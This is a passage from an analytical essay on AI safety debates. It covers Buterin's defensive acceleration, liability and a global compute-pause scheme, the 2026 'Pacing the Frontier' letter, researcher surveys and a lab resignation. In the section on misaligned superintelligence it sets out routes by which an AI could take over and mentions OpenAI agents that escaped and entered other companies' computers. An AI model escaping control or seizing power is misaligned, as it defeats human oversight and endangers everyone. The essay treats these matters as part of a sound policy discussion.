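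He is equally suspicious of plans for one international body to build superintelligence. In 2023 he ran nine small social media polls, asking about three possible controllers of advanced AI on each of three platforms. Each poll asked whether people would rather let one group monopolise it with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The respondents follow a cryptocurrency developer, so they probably dislike central control more than most people do, and they could not choose to let everyone build at once. The polls still suggest that some technology enthusiasts would accept a ten-year delay to prevent one group from controlling AI.

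The usual alternative is to have many competing AIs keep one another in check. Buterin doubts this would last. He has spent years trying to stop any one program from dominating Ethereum, and the leading program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 only because people worked at it. He thinks the strongest of several self-improving AIs might pull so far ahead that nobody could restore the balance.

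### Liability and a worldwide pause button

In the follow-up, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism had come from the AI safety community. These critics argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't enough time to rebuild the world's defences, so governments must also slow down the dangerous work. He accepted that he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and proposed two measures in case the risk is high and time is short.

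The milder proposal is legal liability, which would let victims sue when AI causes harm. Buterin prefers it to detailed rules, which he thinks go out of date quickly. His example is SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

He would first hold the users of AI liable, because they decide what it does and would then demand products that stay under their control. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of any equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a financial reason to secure their computers.

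Liability has two serious gaps. Buterin says it would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. It also relies on the fear of being sued afterwards, which is no help against a disaster that would destroy the courts.

If he were convinced that the world needed something stronger than liability, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. He would use it at a critical moment, when there were signs that nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophe.

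One version would build a special chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or phones. The hardware would run only if it received new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's. Any one of them could stop all of this hardware worldwide by refusing to sign.

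This is a lot of power to give three organisations, especially for someone as wary of central control as Buterin. He would answer that they could only halt everyone together, so no government could exempt its own army. That removes the temptation to use the scheme itself to cheat, but one of the organisations could still threaten to withhold its signature to win an unrelated dispute.

Buterin, who would limit everybody equally, prefers this to the strategy of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

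A d/acc supporter can therefore support a pause. Buterin rejects slowing technology as a permanent strategy, arguing that whoever cheats will eventually get ahead and that a task requiring a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He values a pause because it gives people time to build defences. He claims that a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred complacent ones, but gives no evidence for this. A government that treated the pause as an ordinary regulation would gain far less.

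### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated the two programmes on a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, which posted the episode as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* on its main site in April 2026. a16z crypto's show notes, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, list topics including slowing AI down, open-source software and AI that runs on people's own machines.

Buterin said he was not opposed to AGI but thought reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four, according to a report carried by Coinlive. He argued that more computing power cannot speed up approaches that really involve people and respect their circumstances. The break-even formula used earlier implies that the four extra years would be worthwhile for people alive today if they cut a 10 per cent risk of extinction to about 7 per cent. Buterin did not calculate how much safer the extra time would make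 AGI, but he evidently expects the difference to be large.

Buterin named two dangers, the first being that AI would spread to people who would use it to cause a catastrophe. The second, which keeps him awake according to another Coinlive report, is permanent and inescapable authoritarian control. He therefore wants to slow down and spread power more widely. Amodei also fears AI-powered autocracy but concludes that democracies should build quickly. A researcher's fear of dictatorship is thus a poor guide to how fast they want to go.

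### Who took the idea up

Buterin sought comments on his 2023 essay from both sides of the debate over how fast to develop AI. The people he thanked include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants superintelligence development stopped; Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work; and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. Their comments on the draft don't imply that they endorsed it.

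Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted Buterin's essay there and agreed with much of it, but had mixed feelings about creating a movement and ideology. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, a research funder, praised the essay in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. His notes also discuss existential risk.

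The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, interviewed Buterin at length and drew attention to the def/acc programme at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses. This gives people worried about AI another kind of job besides alignment research at a lab or campaigning for a pause.

Much of the later activity came from people in cryptocurrency. In November 2024 the Ethereum developers' conference held a day of talks on defensive acceleration, with topics including biological defence, computer security and brain technology. The day ended with *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Buterin has also helped direct money from a windfall of donated cryptocurrency to Balvi, a fund that supports vaccines, air cleaning and cheap tests on condition that the work is open source.

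Kevin Owocki writes in *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026) that d/acc has a funding problem and needs people to map the field and check which projects reduce harm. He works at Gitcoin, which raises money for open-source projects, so he has an interest in saying this, but there is an economic case for his claim. Andreessen cites an estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, which he counts in favour of markets. The same estimate is a reason to expect markets to produce too little defence. Clean air in a station, for example, protects everyone who walks through, including people who paid nothing, so a company has trouble charging for it.

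D/acc is much less evident among the alignment researchers and evaluators who make up the core of the safety field. Pachocki at OpenAI comes close when he argues that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself, but he expects much of that protection to come from aligned frontier models, which a handful of companies control. He shares Buterin's interest in defence but may not share his commitment to decentralisation.

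Buterin thinks d/acc might appeal to engineers in particular because it can offer them useful and even profitable things to build, whereas safety advocates mostly tell them to stop and e/acc tells them they are already heroes. That helps with recruitment but makes the label weak evidence of anyone's motives, because a person who simply enjoys building could adopt it without changing much. In the follow-up, he notes that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

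### Technologies that serve both sides

Many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. Software that finds security flaws can help engineers repair them or thieves exploit them. Research on how viruses spread can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Even Starlink, which Buterin lists as a defence, has helped Ukrainian forces direct attacks.

Buterin accepts that the categories blur. He says the same of freedom, since people disagree about whether high taxes reduce it, but nobody concludes that the idea is useless. In the follow-up, he asks only that a tool be naturally more effective for building and protecting than for destroying, which is a matter of degree.

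The reply works well for some of Buterin's examples, such as air filters, which protect a school even if a terrorist owns one too. It works much less well for software that finds security flaws, because the result depends on who uses it first and how quickly others install the fixes. Giving defenders early access would help, but someone would then have to decide who counts as a defender. Buterin wants to avoid handing such decisions to a central authority, so his two aims can conflict, at least in cyber-defence.

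AI safety research has the same problem. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably protects its users but also makes the model more useful to a dictator. Buterin's test would favour safety methods that help many people check and control an AI over those that help only its owner, but most alignment techniques help both groups to some extent.

### Defence against a misaligned superintelligence

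Buterin's examples of successful defence mostly concern problems that people noticed and then spent years solving. London, for example, had smog for generations before its air improved. But if a misaligned superintelligence seized control, people might not get a second attempt.

In the follow-up, he answers by asking how an AI would actually take over. It might hack the world's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another. Cyber-defence would make the hacking harder, biological defence would limit the plague, and better ways of checking information would help against the persuasion. An AI would need to be more capable to overcome all these defences, so developers would have longer to notice that something was wrong.

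This argument works well for AI systems that are dangerous but not overwhelmingly so. OpenAI's escaped agents got into other companies' computers in 2026, and stronger security might have kept them out. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, because the list of attacks includes only those that people have thought of. A much more capable system might find a route that nobody had defended, or gain power gradually as companies and governments handed it more decisions.

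In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth itself keeps speeding up, a small lead widens. In a simple model, an AI's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, and an attacker starts 10 per cent ahead of the AI that defends against it. By the time the defender is ten times as capable as it was, the attacker is eleven times as capable as the defender. With ordinary exponential growth, the gap would still be 10 per cent. Whether defence can keep up therefore depends partly on how recursive self-improvement turns out, a causal question on which people who are enthusiastic about defence can still disagree.

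Buterin had largely conceded the point about superintelligence in the 2023 essay, where he wrote that an AI thinking a thousand times faster than people would defeat any group of humans working with hand-held tools. His long-term solution is for people to merge with AI, so that they share in the superintelligence instead of having to hold it off. They would start with brain-computer interfaces that cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps eventually copy their minds onto computers. Copying a human mind is far beyond present science, so anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years would need either a long slowdown or a solution to alignment before this plan could protect them.

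## What joint statements, surveys and interviews show

Amodei and Buterin each speak only for themselves. Joint statements and surveys are better than essays at showing how common a view is, but they record much less about why people hold it.

### The hope and the request in "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. It had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

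*Pacing the Frontier* opens with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", though this is not guaranteed. It then warns that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories write that "to realize AI's potential", the world may need the option to buy time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

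The benefits therefore appear twice, as a hope and as the reason for wanting more time. Someone who favours restraint might have written that the world needs time to survive. In a commentary that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the phrase giving the benefits as the reason presents AI as a grand good thing needing a little extra care, when he thinks it is more like an explosive. He would have said that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

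Mowshowitz prefers that version too, but he thinks many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had said "stop". He praises its drafters for asking only for preparation, for choosing "pace" over "pause", and for leaving the full extent of the danger unstated, which let people who disagreed about how bad things were sign the same text. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its hopeful phrases may partly reflect what a company's communications staff would accept, so they are poor evidence of what any signatory cares about most.

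The signatories include people who make AI safer and people who make it more capable. Anca Dragan leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Saachi Jain is OpenAI's head of safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, work on capabilities. Karan Singhal, whose job title at OpenAI is "AGI Benefits / Health AI", also signed. Amodei and Carlsmith both signed, although they disagree about whether the benefits currently justify the risk. Jacob Coxon signed too, and resigned from Anthropic two months later.

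The employees who signed the letter are a small share of the workforce. The researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures on the first evening by each company's employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google, including DeepMind. The other employees may have disagreed with the letter, missed it or preferred to stay out of public arguments. Trask's figures cover all staff, from engineers to salespeople, so we do not know what proportion of safety researchers signed.

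Signing carried little risk for many signatories because their employers supported the letter. About a quarter of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the list signed anonymously, so they weren't seeking public credit. But anonymous signatures are even weaker evidence of who wants what, because they don't show the signers' jobs.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, likewise explains that it was not a call to stop, or even to slow down yet. Some reporters, however, described it as a demand to slow down immediately. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opens with staff urging the government to slow the pace of development.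 People who read only the headlines might conclude that a thousand lab employees had come to favor restraint.

### What the signatories wrote in their own words

We can learn more from the personal comments than from the signatures. The table sorts the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* by what they appeal to. The counts come from reading the comments, not from a published study, and another reader would sort some of them differently. The narrow count includes only explicit appeals, while the wide count adds vaguer ones, such as a complaint about "race dynamics" or a reference to "unprecedented" risks. A comment can count in more than one row.

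| What the comment appeals to | Narrow count | Wide count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination between companies or countries | 35 | 43 |
| Catastrophe, such as extinction or loss of control | 14 | 26 |
| Benefits of AI | 12 | 16 |

Coordination comes first partly because the letter is about it. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, for example, wrote that a slowdown has to be global and that there is currently no way to achieve one. A person could hold this belief about what would make a slowdown work whether they wanted AI for its cures or feared it would kill everyone.

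All 12 comments that clearly mention benefits attach a risk or condition to them. Klaudia Krawiecka, a security engineer at Meta who evaluates frontier risks, wrote that AI's potential to improve the world is real, but only if security and oversight keep pace with its capabilities. Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher at Meta, said AI could bring rapid advances that benefit all of humanity, then listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as dangers. Their comments fit the techno-optimist position well because both researchers value safety as a way to get the benefits.

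Other safety staff wrote only about danger or lack of time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and will eventually face problems that take longer to solve. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The letter they were commenting on had already covered the benefits of AI, so they may have seen no need to repeat them.

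Only Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google explained his choice of career. He wrote that he went into AGI safety and alignment because he believes highly capable AI "can go very well or very badly for humanity". Someone who mainly wants the good outcome could naturally say this, and so could someone who mainly wants to avoid the bad one, so even this unusually direct statement of motive doesn't settle which he is.

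None of the 70 comments mentions curing a disease or ending poverty. The benefits they mention are general, such as "a boon for all mankind". Amodei and Clune, by contrast, name particular diseases near the beginning of their essays. Cures may matter less to ordinary employees than to people who run companies, but employees may also be less likely to bring up specific diseases in a short comment on a letter about slowing down.

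An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy did raise the subject in a longer statement elsewhere, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Viemccoy opposes stopping and tells accelerationist followers that they are all "on the side of eliminating death and disease". Viemccoy also supports the letter, because coordination now could prevent disasters, and promises to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent. This is almost explicit techno-optimist safety reasoning. Viemccoy was reassuring people who might see the signature as a betrayal, which also shows how much a person's audience affects which reasons they give.

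The commenters disagree sharply about whether to slow down now. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warns that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good. Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, says a slowdown should direct more research and development at safety without reducing the total. All four could sign a request for tools without contradicting these views.

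### How the wording compares with earlier statements

"Pacing the Frontier" was the latest in a series of public statements about advanced AI. The table compares it with the best-known earlier ones.

| Statement | Request | Benefits mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A flourishing future and a long "AI summer" |
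| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world should make the risk of extinction from AI a priority | None |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Companies should let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | Unprecedented benefits to humanity |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Health and prosperity from AI tools |
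| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | A dramatically better future |

All of these except the one-sentence extinction statement express some hope for what AI could do. Both people who wanted to stop training and people who wanted to keep going while preparing to slow down included it. A hopeful sentence is therefore close to a convention in such letters, and we can't use it to identify which signatories are techno-optimists.

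The more informative difference is which kind of AI signatories expect to provide the benefits. The October 2025 statement associates health and prosperity with AI tools and treats superintelligence as a separate project that the world can do without for now. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" refer to AI's potential in general and ask for control over how fast the frontier moves. Two people who both want an end to cancer could sign different statements because they disagree about another causal question, whether curing it requires superintelligence.

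"Right to Warn" concerned employees' rights and took no position on how fast AI should be developed. Its 13 signatories were current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several anonymous. They said that employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account and that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Neel Nanda signed it and later signed "Pacing the Frontier". He told his followers that a coordinated change of pace might be necessary and would take preparation, so it was obviously good to have the option. A person can support both letters without wanting a pause now.

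The 2023 pause letter has the most systematic record of why people signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories for their reasons. Relatively few were mainly worried that AI would soon wipe out humanity. Many cared more about the speed of competition between companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and many did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much if it did. They signed to draw attention to a problem. This is probably even more true of people who sign a letter asking for tools, which is a less specific and less drastic request.

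The 2023 statements also drew suspicion about the signatories' motives. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes critics who pointed out that some of the main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. This criticism fits the extinction statement best, since *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. The competitive pressure described in "Pacing the Frontier" only partly answers the criticism, because it explains why a lab would not stop for long by itself, but not why a lab with a comfortable lead could not pause briefly.

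People with opposed views on building AI also collaborate on research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has among its co-authors Clune, who is trying to build self-improving AI, and Bengio, who defended the call to prohibit superintelligence. Its other co-authors include Pachocki, Jack Clark and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Both camps evidently share concern about the risk, so that concern is weak evidence of whether a person wants the technology.

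### What AI researchers in general have said

Surveys can avoid some of the problems with open letters, because the people running them choose the questions and respondents don't have to agree on a text. But the largest surveys sampled AI researchers of every kind, most of whom do not work on safety. They were also conducted before AI agents were doing much research, and many respondents have probably changed their minds since.

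In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked the researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the current one, 27 per cent the current pace and 38 per cent a faster one.

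In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore hopeful on balance and also took the worst case seriously. Techno-optimist safety researchers share this combination of beliefs, but most people who hold it apparently do ordinary AI research.

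O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise this survey for treating AI researchers as experts who can predict the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain people are and leaves no room for other concerns. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their criticism applies most strongly to the probability estimates. Asking people which speed they prefer does not require a forecast in the same way, though their answers still depend on what they think extra time would achieve.

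O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. More than three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or other research organisations. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two were roughly equal, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

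Only 29 per cent of respondents agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten disagreed. Many must therefore have thought that AI was good on balance without wanting it as fast as possible. Evidently, they either were unpersuaded by the argument that delay leads to more deaths or had never considered it.

The benefits they expected were mostly modest. Three quarters chose better access to education, 72 per cent easier work and 57 per cent better access to healthcare. They chose from a list taken from a survey of the British public, so these answers do not rule out larger hopes. But someone who expects AI to improve education and make work easier has much less reason to hurry than someone who expects it to defeat ageing.

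O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, and alignment and control for 4 per cent. About 1 per cent worried most that progress would stall or pause.

They present the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives in the media and in policy. It is fair evidence against any claim that AI researchers worry mostly about extinction. But the question asked only for each person's greatest worry, so it cannot show how many would rank extinction second or third. The AI Impacts survey asked everyone directly about the worst outcomes, and more than a third gave them at least a 10 per cent chance. Both results can be true, because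 a person may think a disaster fairly likely and still be more troubled by something already happening.

The 51 per cent who agreed that AGI is inevitable were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, at 5 per cent against 1 per cent of the others. The people who gave these two answers may have been different, but taking AGI seriously seems to make both reactions more likely, whereas doubters tend to worry about hype. A techno-optimist safety researcher and an advocate of a pause may have more in common with each other than with a colleague who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

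Bao and colleagues found a similar mixture among 2,352 AI scientists in research published in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 21 per cent were simply positive. In repeated polls, far fewer of the British and American public are enthusiastic. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the London survey, adds that researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks of AI than its benefits, even though most of them expected the benefits to be at least as large. This is close to Amodei's old habit of talking mostly about risks because he expected the benefits to come anyway, although the respondents' reasons may have been different.

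### What safety researchers have said

There is much less survey evidence on safety researchers themselves. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. They could answer never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible.

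Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". This fits with wanting advanced AI but not wanting to rush, and it counts against the idea that the field as a whole wants AI never to arrive. But people with very different views could choose this answer, from someone who wants to slow down by two years to a supporter of the October 2025 prohibition who hopes scientists will one day agree that superintelligence is safe. Each respondent also had to decide what "soon" meant.

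Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people at most, and the average scores Field gives for them are all consistent with a group of seven. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their answers are useful as an illustration, but not as a measure of what safety researchers in general think.

Field's larger findings link a preference for speed to beliefs about AI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who never wanted AGI disagreed, averaging 1.8. People who thought of AI as a tool without goals of its own also preferred AGI sooner. These results support the suggestion that much of the disagreement over speed comes from differing expectations about the technology. However, Field did not measure how respondents valued future generations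 or people alive today, so his results can't show that values matter less.

Field also found that people who knew little about safety research were less concerned about catastrophe. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the power-seeking argument that Buterin accepts and Amodei disputes. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after he gave them a short passage to read.

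In an earlier and much larger survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a technology company. The respondents generally did not expect AGI within the next five years. Such expectations matter when interpreting what safety researchers said about pauses at the time. Someone who expects AGI to be ten years away may see no point in stopping now, and could change their mind only because the date moved closer.

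FAR AI, a safety research organisation, held long conversations with 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. The interviewer warned readers not to treat the results as a systematic survey. Not every topic came up in every conversation, so the number of people who expressed a view is only a minimum for how many held it and thought it worth mentioning. The complaints about unhelpful advocacy of a pause therefore don't show what share of the field opposed one. An expert who criticised the campaign might still have wanted a pause but thought that demanding it in 2023 used up goodwill too early.

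The best recent interviews are by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants still disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Almost all preferred measures to make the companies' work more transparent.

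Two researchers who doubted red lines appear to care about losing AI's benefits, as a techno-optimist would. One, at a frontier lab, argued that a fixed threshold might not be very dangerous when AI reached it, and that banning further progress could then do harm. The other, a former lab researcher, said that a limit set too early could "handicap beneficial development", while one set too late would be useless.

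Other objections concerned the design and enforcement of restrictions rather than the benefits of AI. A precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the real danger, and a vague one is hard to enforce. One lab researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control. Someone who wanted AI development to stop immediately could share all these doubts, so opposition to a particular restriction is weak evidence that a person wants the technology, unless they also say what they would accept instead.

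Field and colleagues also suggest how a lab can shape its employees' beliefs. Everyone they interviewed at a frontier company reported regular internal discussions of self-improving AI. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics said that discussing the same topic could make a colleague look like a crackpot. Participants gave several explanations for the difference, which can all be true: lab staff have watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, believers in rapid progress are more likely to join labs, and companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. The interviews took place at a single point in time, so they cannot distinguish people whom a lab persuaded from people who arrived convinced.

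The sample also has limits. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some came through contacts made at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. The published job descriptions for lab participants give only "research scientist", so readers cannot compare safety staff with colleagues who improve capabilities.

### The questions still to ask

None of these surveys asked a representative group of safety researchers at frontier labs whether they want AI built, or why. The big surveys had thousands of respondents but few from the labs. The smaller ones reached alignment researchers but mostly asked about risks, forecasts and policies. Struckman and Kupiec's project came closest to asking about motives, but it concerned people who had signed a letter in favour of a pause.

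A survey would reveal more by stating the facts and asking for a choice than by asking "why do you work here?", because respondents can answer that question with the most flattering reason. It could ask them to suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, that a worldwide pause would certainly hold for one year, and that every country would resume afterwards. Respondents would then choose between building now and pausing, with the researcher varying how much the year would reduce the risk. On the earlier break-even figures, someone who counts only people alive today should accept the delay if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who gives full weight to future generations, and sees little other danger in waiting, should accept it for a reduction of about 0.1 points.

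Fixing the facts this way would remove disagreements about China, cheating and the speed of safety research, and leave mostly differences in values. Respondents often bring their own doubts to a hypothetical, so a lab employee who thinks pauses never hold may answer as if this one would fail. But fixing the facts would still distinguish researchers who oppose a pause because they think it would fail from those who would oppose it even if it worked.

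*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes testing lab employees' willingness to act by asking whether they would publicly sign any version of a pledge to stop work if enough others did the same. This condition weakens the usual excuse that stopping alone achieves nothing. An employee who would sign is prepared to risk a salary and a career to slow AI down. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since it could come from hope that AI will produce cures, doubt that colleagues would keep their word, or the need for a steady income.

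## What their conduct shows

A researcher who longs for a cure for Alzheimer's and one who wants to get rich might both work at a frontier lab and praise AI's benefits. To tell them apart, we need to look for something that one is much more likely to do than the other, which is usually something that requires a sacrifice.

As an invented example, suppose half of a lab's employees care mainly about how AI turns out and half care mainly about money. Shortly before receiving their shares, 20 per cent of the first group would resign over safety, but only 2 per cent of the second would. Someone who resigns is then ten times as likely to care mainly about AI as about money. Someone who stays is still about 45 per cent likely to care mainly about AI, down from 50 per cent. On these numbers, resigning is strong evidence that a person cares mainly about AI, but staying is only very weak evidence that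 they care mainly about money.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher.

In October *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarised them for Chinese readers. Coxon recalled that the job at first felt much like other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but it seemed he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. By the time he left, he was frightened of the models Anthropic was about to train, or at least of the generation after them, because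 humans might start to lose control of AI research. The enjoyment he describes is closer to Olah's fascination with neural networks than to Amodei's hope for cures.

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought his colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone to develop such systems.

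In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected racing to eventually force the company to skip steps in overseeing its models, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His charge against Anthropic is therefore mostly a prediction that outsiders cannot yet check. But a former employee who mainly wanted to hurt the company or get attention would have been tempted to allege something worse.

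Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, was preparing to go public. That stake doesn't explain his behaviour very well, because he accused OpenAI too, and the restraint he wants would probably make its shares less valuable. Owning OpenAI shares may have made it easier for him to give up shares in Anthropic.

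The timing of the resignation is more revealing than the number of shares, which Coxon did not disclose. If he had waited two months, he could have collected some of them and then published almost the same warning. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who left over safety after years of work and presumably with their shares. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which meant giving up future salaries.

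He did gain attention, and the post had 159 million views when Newton (2026) wrote about it two days later in *The AI safety vibe shift*. But nobody could have counted on that response, and such fame is a risky substitute for a well-paid career. The resignation is good evidence that Coxon believed his own warning. It is little evidence of how much he wanted AI's benefits, because he could have been too frightened to continue whether he longed for them or never thought about them.

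Coxon said the warning was not a "marketing stunt", a suspicion many people have about AI companies. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people can reasonably accuse the companies of marketing, shifting blame, and trying to shape regulation in their own favour. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is a good reply to the charge that the warnings are advertising, but it makes the leaders' decision to build AI harder to explain, because they cannot say they doubted the danger.

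Others left the labs for different reasons. According to 不懂经, some of the eight feared losing control of AI, some opposed military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. They had known about the risks when they joined, and in some cases joined because of them, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. 不懂经 adds that a company may let departing staff keep shares they already own only if they agree not to criticise it. A researcher who leaves quietly may therefore agree fully with Coxon's post.

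### Evan Hubinger's decision to stay

The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that there was still no "plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and no clear progress towards one.

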